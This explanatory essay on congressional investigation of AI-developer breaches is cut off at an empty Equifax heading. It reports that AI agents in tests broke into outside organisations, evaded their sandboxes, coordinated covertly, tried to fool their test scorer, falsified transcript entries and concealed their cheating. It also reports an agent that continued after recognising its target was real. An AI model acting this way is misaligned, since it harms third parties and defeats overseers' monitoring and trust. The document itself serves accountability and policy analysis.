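# How Congress should investigate security breaches at AI developers

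## The 2026 incidents and how Congress investigates a company

A congressional investigation is an inquiry by a committee of the US House of Representatives or Senate into a matter on which Congress might legislate. Committees investigate private companies as well as government agencies, and they regularly examine security breaches (unauthorised access to computer systems or data). In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, disclosed an unfamiliar kind of breach, in which AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations during testing. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. By September, senators of both parties were writing to OpenAI for answers. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so different committee chairs will decide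 what happens to those requests.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be separate from the internet and from its other systems. It had also switched off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products, to see the most a model could do. Two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model for internal use only, which drove most of the intrusion.

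The figures on scale come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI. The experiments involved tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and divided up work among themselves. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

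Many of these agents had tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions, but METR concluded five weeks later that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

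Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 production workers, which process datasets on Hugging Face's live platform. They took full control of at least one underlying machine, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

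Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It published its disclosure on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by its agents. OpenAI's staff connected this activity to the intrusion on 20 July and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public the next day. The full technical report followed on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

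It is harder to judge whether OpenAI could have acted sooner. Metz and Stone's Bloomberg article, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, highlights OpenAI's admission that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet in late May. A monitoring tool also raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders took an internal service offline after finding that agents had taken it over, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the agents' message board or grasp what it meant. That may well be right, but METR's review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the public account of who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

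### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported for the Anadolu news agency that in six runs, the earliest in April, three different models had broken into three organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a hidden item. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that built the test environments.

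In the worst of the three cases, which spanned four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the fictional target, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it about an hour later. In the third, an unreleased model compromised a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

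Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, by O'Neill and Ghaffary, reported that neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed the intrusions earlier. Anthropic conceded that it could have done more to review its logs.

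A human mistake left Anthropic's models connected, whereas OpenAI's agents got out by themselves, as Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026) noted. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the model. That label fits the open connection better than it fits what followed, since Opus 4.7 at one point recognised that its target was probably real and carried on.

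According to Reuters, Meta has also reported a breach by its own agents. Reuters also found that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, told Reuters he suspected there were further incidents that companies had missed or kept quiet. He gave no evidence, but Anthropic found its own cases only because it looked for them.

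### Three kinds of case

These events differ in who broke into what. The most familiar kind is an outsider's attack on an AI company. BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets* describes an earlier attack of this kind, in which an intruder reached the stored secrets of Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that hosts users' applications. The company revoked the compromised access tokens, wrote to the affected users and called in outside experts. Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's models, but an attack on a developer such as OpenAI would look much the same.

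Sometimes the weak point is a vendor, an outside firm that supplies a developer with testing, data, hosting or software. In November 2025 OpenAI told users of its developer platform that an intruder at Mixpanel, a web analytics firm, had exported details such as their names and email addresses. The intruder did not get in through OpenAI's own systems. On 31 March 2026 attackers compromised Axios, a software tool that many developers build into their products (no relation to the news site). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that user data was accessed, NE Herald reported. A vendor can also cause trouble without any intruder, by setting up a test wrongly or misunderstanding what the developer wants.

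Other break-ins are carried out by the developer's own agents, and the Hugging Face incident is the best documented of these. In such cases, the company under investigation is the source of the attack, and it controls both the models and most of the records of what they did.

An incident can be of more than one kind. On 16 July Hugging Face appeared to be the victim of an unknown outsider; five days later the same incident was a case about OpenAI's agents. The Anthropic incidents involve both a vendor and Anthropic's own agents. A committee that classifies an incident too early may write to the wrong company, or to only one of the two that hold the evidence.

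### The stages of an inquiry

No law sets the order of a committee's steps, but most inquiries into companies follow a similar course. They begin with a request letter, which asks the company for answers or documents but does not legally require it to comply. The letter usually sets a deadline and often asks the company to preserve its records.

For example, in the outgoing Congress, Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September with 16 detailed questions and a deadline of 1 October. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Hawley used the six-page letter to ask for a timeline of the incident with exact times, the identity of every model involved, and the reasons for continuing the tests after the early signs. He also asked for source code, logs, internal communications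 and OpenAI's agreements with its outside reviewers. In reply to press questions, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had already carried out an extensive investigation and released a detailed report (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

After the letter, the company's lawyers and committee staff negotiate over which documents matter and how fast the company can deliver them. The documents tend to arrive in batches. The company may withhold some as privileged, claiming a legal ground such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice. If the talks fail, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to produce documents or testify. Refusing to obey a valid subpoena is contempt of Congress and can lead to a court case.

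Committee staff use documents to decide whom to question. A transcribed interview is voluntary questioning by the staff, recorded word for word and usually closed to the public. A deposition is questioning under oath outside a hearing, usually under subpoena. Transcribed interviews are common for senior executives too. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) noted in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was due to give one to three House committees on 1 December, with the company's general counsel to follow the next day.

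A public hearing normally comes late, once members know what to ask. The committee then issues a report in which it sets out its findings and recommends changes in the law, or refers evidence of a crime to the Justice Department. Many inquiries skip stages, and some never get beyond the letter.

### Majority, minority and jurisdiction

The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees. A chair decides what the committee investigates, controls most of its staff, calls the hearings and picks most of the witnesses. The majority also controls subpoenas. In many House committees the chair can issue them alone, while many Senate committees require either a vote or the consent of the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

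Without that power, members of the minority can still write letters, question witnesses and publish their own reports, and House rules entitle them to call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. But they cannot make anyone answer. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Altman separately about the agents' use of public websites. Neither his letter nor Hawley's obliged OpenAI to reply, but only Hawley's party had the votes to compel an answer.

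No committee has sole jurisdiction over AI. Each chamber's rules divide committee work by subject, and a breach at an AI developer involves several subjects.

| Committee | Ground for investigating an AI breach |
|---|---|
| House Oversight and Government Reform | May investigate any matter, including one that belongs to another committee |
| House Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce and consumer protection |
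| House Homeland Security | Domestic cybersecurity |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Research and technical standards |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Interstate commerce, science and technology policy |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Cybersecurity; its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has a broad mandate that extends to computer fraud |
| House Judiciary and Senate Judiciary | Criminal law, including the law on computer intrusion |
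| House and Senate Intelligence | Attacks by foreign governments, mostly in closed session |

The OpenAI inquiry is an unusual subject for a subcommittee on disaster management, and Hawley connected the two by asking what would happen if agents hacked into banks, utilities and other critical infrastructure. Overlap between committees can be useful when they pool their work, as the three House committees planned to do with Huang. Otherwise, a company may face several sets of questions about the same week in July.

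The 120th Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to subpoena. Hawley loses his chair, and his successor can renew, widen or drop his requests. The National Law Review names Robert Garcia as incoming chair of House Oversight, Jamie Raskin of House Judiciary and Sheldon Whitehouse of Senate Judiciary. It lists AI safety and cybersecurity among the new majority's likely priorities, though some way down. Garcia has said that his first priority is corruption in the Trump administration, and an AI breach will have to compete with that for staff and hearing time. But if the administration refuses to hand over documents, the National Law Review expects investigators to turn to private companies, which have more to lose by refusing.

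### What "rigorous" and "independent" mean

Almost anyone who proposes an investigation will promise that it will be rigorous and independent, but an investigation can be one without being the other.

An investigation is rigorous if the investigators had the complete record, someone preserved it before it could change or disappear, and the investigators checked it against a second source and published enough for others to test the findings. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI wiped the agents' message board as a side effect of rebuilding the compromised service in early July, though it had by then saved a copy of the old storage. The transcripts, which record each agent's messages, reasoning and tool use, are not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Separate records from the two companies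 did point to the same event. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation.

METR's own review could not meet the standard it sets for outside investigations. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported METR's view that outside investigators need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff.

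An investigation is independent to the extent that the company under investigation does not choose the investigators, decide what they can see, pay them, or have the last word on what they publish. The METR and Redwood review met only some of these conditions. The reviewers took no fee, but OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information.

A congressional committee does well on three of the four counts, because the company does not choose the committee's members, pay its staff or edit its report. The committee's access to information is less certain, because the company picks the documents as long as the committee relies on request letters.

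## The case for voluntary cooperation, and what it produced in 2026

One view is that the company should establish the facts about a breach. Its engineers investigate, it publishes what they find, and its executives answer questions from members of Congress. Committees that take this view rely on request letters, briefings and willing witnesses, and subpoena only companies that refuse to engage at all.

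OpenAI has come close to arguing for this in public. When senators wrote to the company in September, its spokesperson Nate Evans pointed to the report it had already published on "what happened, what we learned" and what it was changing, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Evans offered the senators nothing new, though he did not say Congress should stop asking.

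Some members have also asked for information rather than demanding it. On 31 July Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and Democratic ranking member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity in the outgoing Congress, jointly asked Altman for a briefing, without setting a deadline or requesting documents. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), they raised serious doubts about how OpenAI secures and monitors its tests, but also wrote that they "look forward to working with industry" on the problem.

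The White House prefers voluntary commitments too. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on AI safety, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It covers how the companies police themselves, not how they answer to Congress, but anyone who trusts a company to police itself has less reason to want a congressional committee to examine its files.

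### Why a committee might choose cooperation

Voluntary cooperation gets information out quickly. OpenAI told the public about its agents' role a day after discovering it, and its full technical report came out two weeks before Hawley opened his inquiry. Without those disclosures, committee staff would have had to negotiate for the logs and then find someone who could interpret them.

A second argument is that executives will be less candid if they expect their statements to be used in a lawsuit, because they will let lawyers write them. Kevin Mandia, then head of the security firm FireEye, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2021 that companies needed a confidential way to report intrusions, because disclosure exposes them to legal claims.

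OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support, because its August report contains much of the best evidence against the company. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first entry on the agents' message board dates from 12 May. The agents gained internet access on 26 May and administrative access on 26 June, and they found and used Hugging Face credentials between 10 and 12 July. Hawley called it "reckless" to have kept testing after the early signs, and *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the evidence for that charge came from OpenAI.

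OpenAI also faces a lawsuit, which a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed on 29 September under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit. After seeing all this, a lawyer at another developer might well advise publishing less after a similar incident.

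The log of a successful attack is also sensitive, because it is partly a set of instructions for repeating the attack. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software and handled other people's credentials. This is a good reason not to publish raw logs, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a committee that agrees to keep them confidential. Advocates of cooperation tend to treat publishing the logs and sharing them with a committee as the same thing.

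The strongest evidence for the voluntary approach is that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records and find its three break-ins. On 4 August, OpenAI published a note on further incidents in outside tests of its models, and two days later it presented the Hugging Face case at Black Hat, a security conference. A subpoena would have been very unlikely to produce any of this within three weeks.

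### Meetings and briefings in July

The first contacts between Congress and OpenAI after the disclosure were private. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, reported that Altman was due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's vice-chair, in Warner's office in the last week of July. Warner's spokesperson confirmed the plan but would not disclose the agenda. If they discussed the breach, other members cannot use what Altman said, and nobody can check it against what OpenAI published a month later.

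The briefing that Ogles and Ramirez requested would have had the same weakness. Briefings can be useful because staff can ask naive questions and engineers can speak informally. But they are usually closed and often leave no record, so a committee that relies on one later may have only its own notes. Ramirez evidently did not think a briefing was enough. Ten days after she asked for one, she signed two letters calling for public logs, written answers and oversight hearings.

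### The August letters

Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent both of those letters on 10 August, along with a third to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. In the letter to OpenAI, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), Casar, Doris Matsui and 27 other members asked Altman 23 numbered questions. The letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had 17 questions and 22 signatories, all of whom had also signed the OpenAI letter. Both companies had until 24 August to reply.

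In the third letter, the members asked Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could do so. Johnson had met Altman in June and afterwards spoke of a "light touch" framework for AI.

OpenAI answered on 31 August, a week late. According to Casar (2026), its response mostly pointed to material that was already public: the Black Hat talk, its own blog post, the METR and Redwood review, and reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI also promised to monitor its agents' tools and actions more closely, and said it had made the internet harder to reach from tests and was developing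 a way to shut systems down automatically.

For now, people still make that decision. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), the current rule sends an alert to researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is an improvement on June, when staff let a test continue after an alarm.

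OpenAI did not send the logs. Mother Jones reported that the company had handed over some of them, but Casar wrote that it had released none. Reuters, which saw the reply, also found no log of the hack.

The table sorts the main questions by what OpenAI had published or sent by 2 September, when Casar wrote back.

| Subject of the question | Status | What OpenAI provided or left out |
|---|---|---|
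| When the agents escaped, and when OpenAI noticed and told Hugging Face | Answered | Dates for the main steps, in the August report |
| Steps to prevent a repeat | Partly answered | New monitoring and access controls; silence on whether it would guarantee no recurrence |
| Which models took part | Partly answered | Named GPT-5.6 Sol; kept back details of the internal model |
| The agents' instructions and the scoring of the test | Partly answered | Descriptions, but not the instructions or scoring rules themselves |
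| How often its models had reached the internet without permission | Partly answered | Acknowledged earlier activity in May and June, but gave no count |
| Reports that monitoring was disconnected in earlier tests | Unanswered | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| The models' risk classification, and whether the required safeguards were in place | Unanswered | No level, date or name of the person responsible |
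| How often internal models overstepped their limits in the past year, and whom OpenAI told | Unanswered | No figures |
| Whether OpenAI had informed law enforcement or any agency | Unanswered | Named none |
| What became of the credentials and data the agents took | Unanswered | No account of what was kept or where it went |
| Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action | Unanswered | No assurance either way |

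OpenAI was most forthcoming about the July attack, which Hugging Face had already made public. It said much less about how common such episodes were, whom it had told, and whether it had followed its own rules. A committee considering new law would most want answers to those questions, because they would help show whether the attack was an isolated event.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for leaving some of the members' questions unanswered. Counting every time in a year that an internal model exceeded its limits might require a review on the scale of Anthropic's, and the members had allowed two weeks. No company could honestly guarantee that such an incident would never happen again, so OpenAI's failure to do so tells us little. But OpenAI should be able to look up when it graded these models and at what level, because its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for grading dangerous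 capabilities, ties safeguards to that grade. It should also know whether it called the FBI. Time and cost do not explain why it left those questions unanswered.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the day of the deadline. Casar called this response insufficient too, saying it did not fully answer most of the questions. Anthropic did not say how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, or which of its own systems a compromised model could reach. Casar also asked which models and dates Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the company could now say the three known break-ins were the only ones.

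The most technically demanding question concerned Anthropic's view that the incidents were operational failures. That view depended on the models believing that the internet they could see was simulated, and the published evidence for this seemed to be the models' own written reasoning. But Anthropic's researchers had previously found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, the members therefore asked whether Anthropic had checked in some other way that the models held this belief, for instance by rerunning the test under changed conditions.

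Anthropic said it had run follow-up experiments but gave few results. It disclosed that Mythos 5 had correctly reasoned that publishing its software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, and had then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic was candid to volunteer this, but it weakens the company's explanation, because the model had considered the right possibility and rejected it. Without the logs or the experimental results, outsiders cannot tell how far to trust Anthropic's account.

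Voluntary disclosure did help Casar in one way, by giving him grounds to press Anthropic for more. Once OpenAI had published its technical report, he could ask Anthropic for one of comparable depth, with a full timeline and the complete findings of a review that METR had agreed to carry out. Because OpenAI had admitted to missing early signs, he could also ask whether anyone at Anthropic or its vendor Irregular had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July, the day Anthropic began its review. Such competition can raise the standard of disclosure without a legal order, but only if at least one company publishes something substantial, and only on the subjects that company has chosen to discuss.

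Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. He had no way to enforce that date or the one before it.

### Three senators write to OpenAI

Before the next letters went out, outside researchers discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to communicate for weeks. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September that the operation appeared to be broader than the company had acknowledged, and asked him to answer seven questions by 24 September.

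Blumenthal asked for a list of every website the agents had used to coordinate. He also asked why OpenAI had not disclosed these incidents, since the researchers suspected that it had known about the German site by June and had cut off access. But OpenAI may not have known, and a company can report only what it has found. In this case, outsiders found thousands of its agents' messages on the open web.

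Blumenthal also worried about future investigations. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra six days earlier and acknowledged that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. If investigators can no longer follow an agent's reasoning in its transcript, OpenAI's next internal investigation may be less informative than the last, however cooperative the company is. Blumenthal is not neutral, since he has a bill that would require independent audits, but his concern is valid regardless of the bill.

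On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models, AP reported. Such access would meet the objection about sensitive details, since the information would go to government specialists rather than to the public, but it would still depend on Altman's consent.

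Hawley's letter of 9 September had the majority's backing. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026), which broke the news of his inquiry, reported his complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the incident. According to MeriTalk, Hawley objected that the outside reviewers could not question the internal model, which was involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity. He also asked about a second wave of attacks, aimed at OpenAI's own systems, and requested a list of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

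OpenAI's answers to Hawley's 16 questions were due on 1 October. No public record shows what, if anything, OpenAI sent him by then or since. There is also no record of Anthropic sending him anything, though his letter was not addressed to Anthropic. OpenAI may have cooperated fully in private, as companies often do with a chair, but if so, the public has not benefited so far. The senator who takes over the subcommittee in January will need Hawley's files to find out whether OpenAI cooperated.

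On the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI was talking about rules for building AI, and a company can consistently want binding rules while preferring to answer Congress voluntarily. Still, its reasoning is a problem for anyone who would leave the fact-finding to the companies, because if competitive pressure makes voluntary safety promises unreliable, it probably makes voluntary disclosure of safety failures unreliable too.

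### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said he had invited Altman and that Altman had declined, which he was free to do because an invitation carries no legal duty. The hearing took place a day before OpenAI's documents were due, so senators could not count on having them when they questioned witnesses.

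Chris Painter, METR's president, knew more about the incident than any other witness. He told senators that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. This was valuable evidence from someone outside OpenAI. But METR had not examined OpenAI's investigation, so Painter could not tell Hawley why staff let the tests go on. None of the other witnesses spoke for OpenAI either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, talked mainly about what might happen once AI systems build their successors.

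The senators spent much of the session on policy because nobody was there to answer for OpenAI. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that negligence and consumer-protection law might already cover some cases, but that criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent. Senators disagreed about whether stricter rules would give China an advantage.

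Several exchanges concerned voluntary disclosure. Andy Kim, the ranking member, worried that policymakers do not know how many incidents have occurred, because companies may never report them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Painter urged companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work. Blumenthal dismissed the White House accord, signed the day before, saying that companies could simply stop being "morally bound".

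Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, may have made the best case for cooperation that day. He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system steered the intruder towards the utility's operating network and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Gaudette wanted updated legal authority for sharing information about attacks, and a clearer federal contact for operators during an attack. Operators under attack need to know within hours what the attackers are doing, and a congressional inquiry is too slow to tell them.

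His example does not apply well to OpenAI, however. A utility under attack wants help and loses little by telling the government about its attacker, while OpenAI would be telling the government about itself.

### When companies have been willing to testify

Earlier hearings support that distinction. On 23 February 2021 the Senate Intelligence Committee heard from Mandia, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, and the heads of SolarWinds and the security firm CrowdStrike about a Russian espionage campaign. The intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. FireEye discovered the campaign while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools, and it published its findings although no general federal law required it to.

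The witnesses came voluntarily, and the hearing was productive. Smith told the senators that companies should have a duty to report significant attacks, and in 2022 Congress passed a reporting law for operators of critical infrastructure. Mandia could explain how the intruders worked because his staff had detected them, so a subpoena to FireEye would probably have added little.

Yet the committee heard only from those who chose to attend, and Amazon, whose cloud servers the intruders had used, did not. The senators also could not easily check what the others said. Smith assured Congress that year that the attackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product. In 2024 Renee Dudley reported for ProPublica, in *Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security and Left U.S. Government Vulnerable to Russian Hack, Whistleblower Says*, that a former employee had warned Microsoft for years about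 a weakness that the same attackers later used. Smith's assurance may be defensible under a narrow definition of "vulnerability", because an intruder needed deep access to a customer's network before using the weakness. But if the senators had seen the internal warnings, they would have known to ask about them.

Anthropic's appearance before the House Homeland Security Committee on 17 December 2025 also went smoothly. The month before, it had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models in attacks on about 30 organisations. The committee asked Amodei to testify, but Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. A specialist was arguably a better witness than the chief executive for a hearing about how the attackers had used Claude.

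FireEye and Anthropic could each say that someone else was the attacker and that they had raised the alarm. Companies in that position have good reason to appear voluntarily, so a committee investigating an outsider's attack on a developer can expect to learn a lot without subpoenas. OpenAI was in a much harder position in September 2026, because its own agents had done the hacking, its staff had let the tests continue, and a group had just sued it. It still told the public a good deal about what its agents had done, but very little about what its managers had known. A committee that needs to know what the managers knew will have to obtain internal messages and question the people who wrote them.

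## The case for committees compelling the evidence

When House Democrats asked OpenAI for its logs, the company cited the review by METR and Redwood as part of its answer. Casar replied that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was not the same as releasing the logs, and noted that the reviewers could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. He objected more to OpenAI setting the terms of the review than to METR.

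A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers has an interest in how the public understands the event, even if everyone who works there is honest. A congressional committee can subpoena evidence that the company would rather not show and publish what it obtains. Its members can also propose and vote on a law to deal with the problem. Regulators can usually investigate only possible violations of the laws they enforce, but Congress can also investigate whether the law has gaps.

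Compulsion may also help employees. An engineer who thinks managers mishandled an alarm may hesitate to tell a senator, out of loyalty or because of a confidentiality agreement. An engineer who is subpoenaed can truthfully say that they had to comply.

Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, took this side early, calling for a congressional investigation after reports that OpenAI's agents had also exploited a weakness in a customer's environment at the cloud company Modal Labs. Modal said that nobody had compromised its own infrastructure. An open letter on Public Citizen's website, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, urged Congress to start immediately and linked the investigation to binding federal standards for AI companies. When Hawley opened his inquiry in September, Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) included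 the view that it was "only a start". That seems fair, since Hawley had so far only sent a letter.

Some Democrats have already called for sworn testimony in a case about export controls on chips. After Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, Andy Kim wrote that Huang and two cabinet secretaries "must also testify under oath" before the Senate Banking Committee, as Hendrix and Jackson recorded. Kim is also the ranking member of Hawley's subcommittee, and he was at the "Rogue AI" hearing, which Altman declined to attend. Compelling a witness would give him testimony under oath and a named person who has to answer follow-up questions, neither of which OpenAI provided in its written reply to Casar.

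### The Levin Center method

A committee can use a subpoena to get documents and witnesses, but it has to know what to ask for, and members can easily waste the power. The fullest advice on using it well comes from the Levin Center at Wayne State University's law school. The center is named after Carl Levin, a Democrat who represented Michigan in the Senate for 36 years. He led the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the Senate's main body for long inquiries into companies, and Elise Bean was his staff director there. In *Article One*, her testimony to a House committee on modernising Congress, Bean (2021) described the center's main purpose as strengthening oversight through research and training. That includes oversight of private companies as well as government agencies, and Levin and Bean (2018) use "oversight" and "investigation" to cover both.

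In an article for The Hill about what House Democrats should do with a majority, Bean urged them to aim for the "gold standard" of factual, bipartisan investigations directed at policy. She warned that copying the partisan inquiries of some Republicans would generate "more noise than light". The method that Levin's staff used and the center promotes follows a fairly fixed order.

An investigation should begin with a question that is about a problem Congress could do something about and is narrow enough for documents to answer. "Are AI agents dangerous?" is too broad. "Why did OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June, and what rule would have made them stop?" meets both requirements. The features that the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found in successful congressional investigations included a clear legislative focus, enough staff, and support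 from the leaders of both parties.

Next, the majority and minority staff work as one team. They plan the inquiry together, read the same documents and attend the same interviews. The chair gives up some control, and the two sides will sometimes waste time arguing over the wording of a letter. But the company cannot give one party a friendlier account than the other, and the minority has less reason to dismiss the findings. Joint work also helps an inquiry continue if an election changes who runs the committee. If Hawley's staff shared their files with Kim's, whoever takes over in January will not have to start again.

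*Improving Congressional Oversight*, an essay published by the Federalist Society, also claims that bipartisan inquiries work especially well on shared concerns, and lists cybersecurity first among them. The 2026 letters give this some support, because Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Altman on the same day with overlapping complaints. But they wrote separately, as did most of the other members who wrote to OpenAI. Training may help a little. According to POGO, more than 300 congressional staff have taken the two-day course it runs with the Levin Center and the Lugar Center, which staff from both parties attend together.

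The staff then collect documents before they interview anyone. They build a timeline from emails, chats and logs, and question witnesses about its gaps and contradictions. A manager asked whether anyone raised concerns in June can honestly say that he does not remember, but that is harder to say about a message he answered within four minutes. Levin's inquiry into JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading losses shows how useful such records can be. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had at first dismissed the matter as "a complete tempest in a teapot", but the subcommittee's staff obtained internal emails and recordings of phone calls, which showed traders understating losses that eventually exceeded $6 billion.

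Levin and the ranking member, John McCain, released a report of about 300 pages on those losses the day before the hearing. Committees reverse this step more often than any other, holding the hearing before they release a report. A report lets members ask about specific findings, which the witnesses then have to dispute or explain. When the hearing comes first, as it did with "Rogue AI", members are still trying to find out what happened while they question witnesses on camera.

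After the hearing, the staff draft bills, refer possible offences to prosecutors or regulators, and write to the company months later to ask whether it has made the changes it promised. Many committees skip this follow-up, probably because nobody notices when they do. It matters more than usual for AI developers because OpenAI has already promised a lot, including automated shutdown, and someone will need to check whether the shutdown works.

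### The Equifax inquiries

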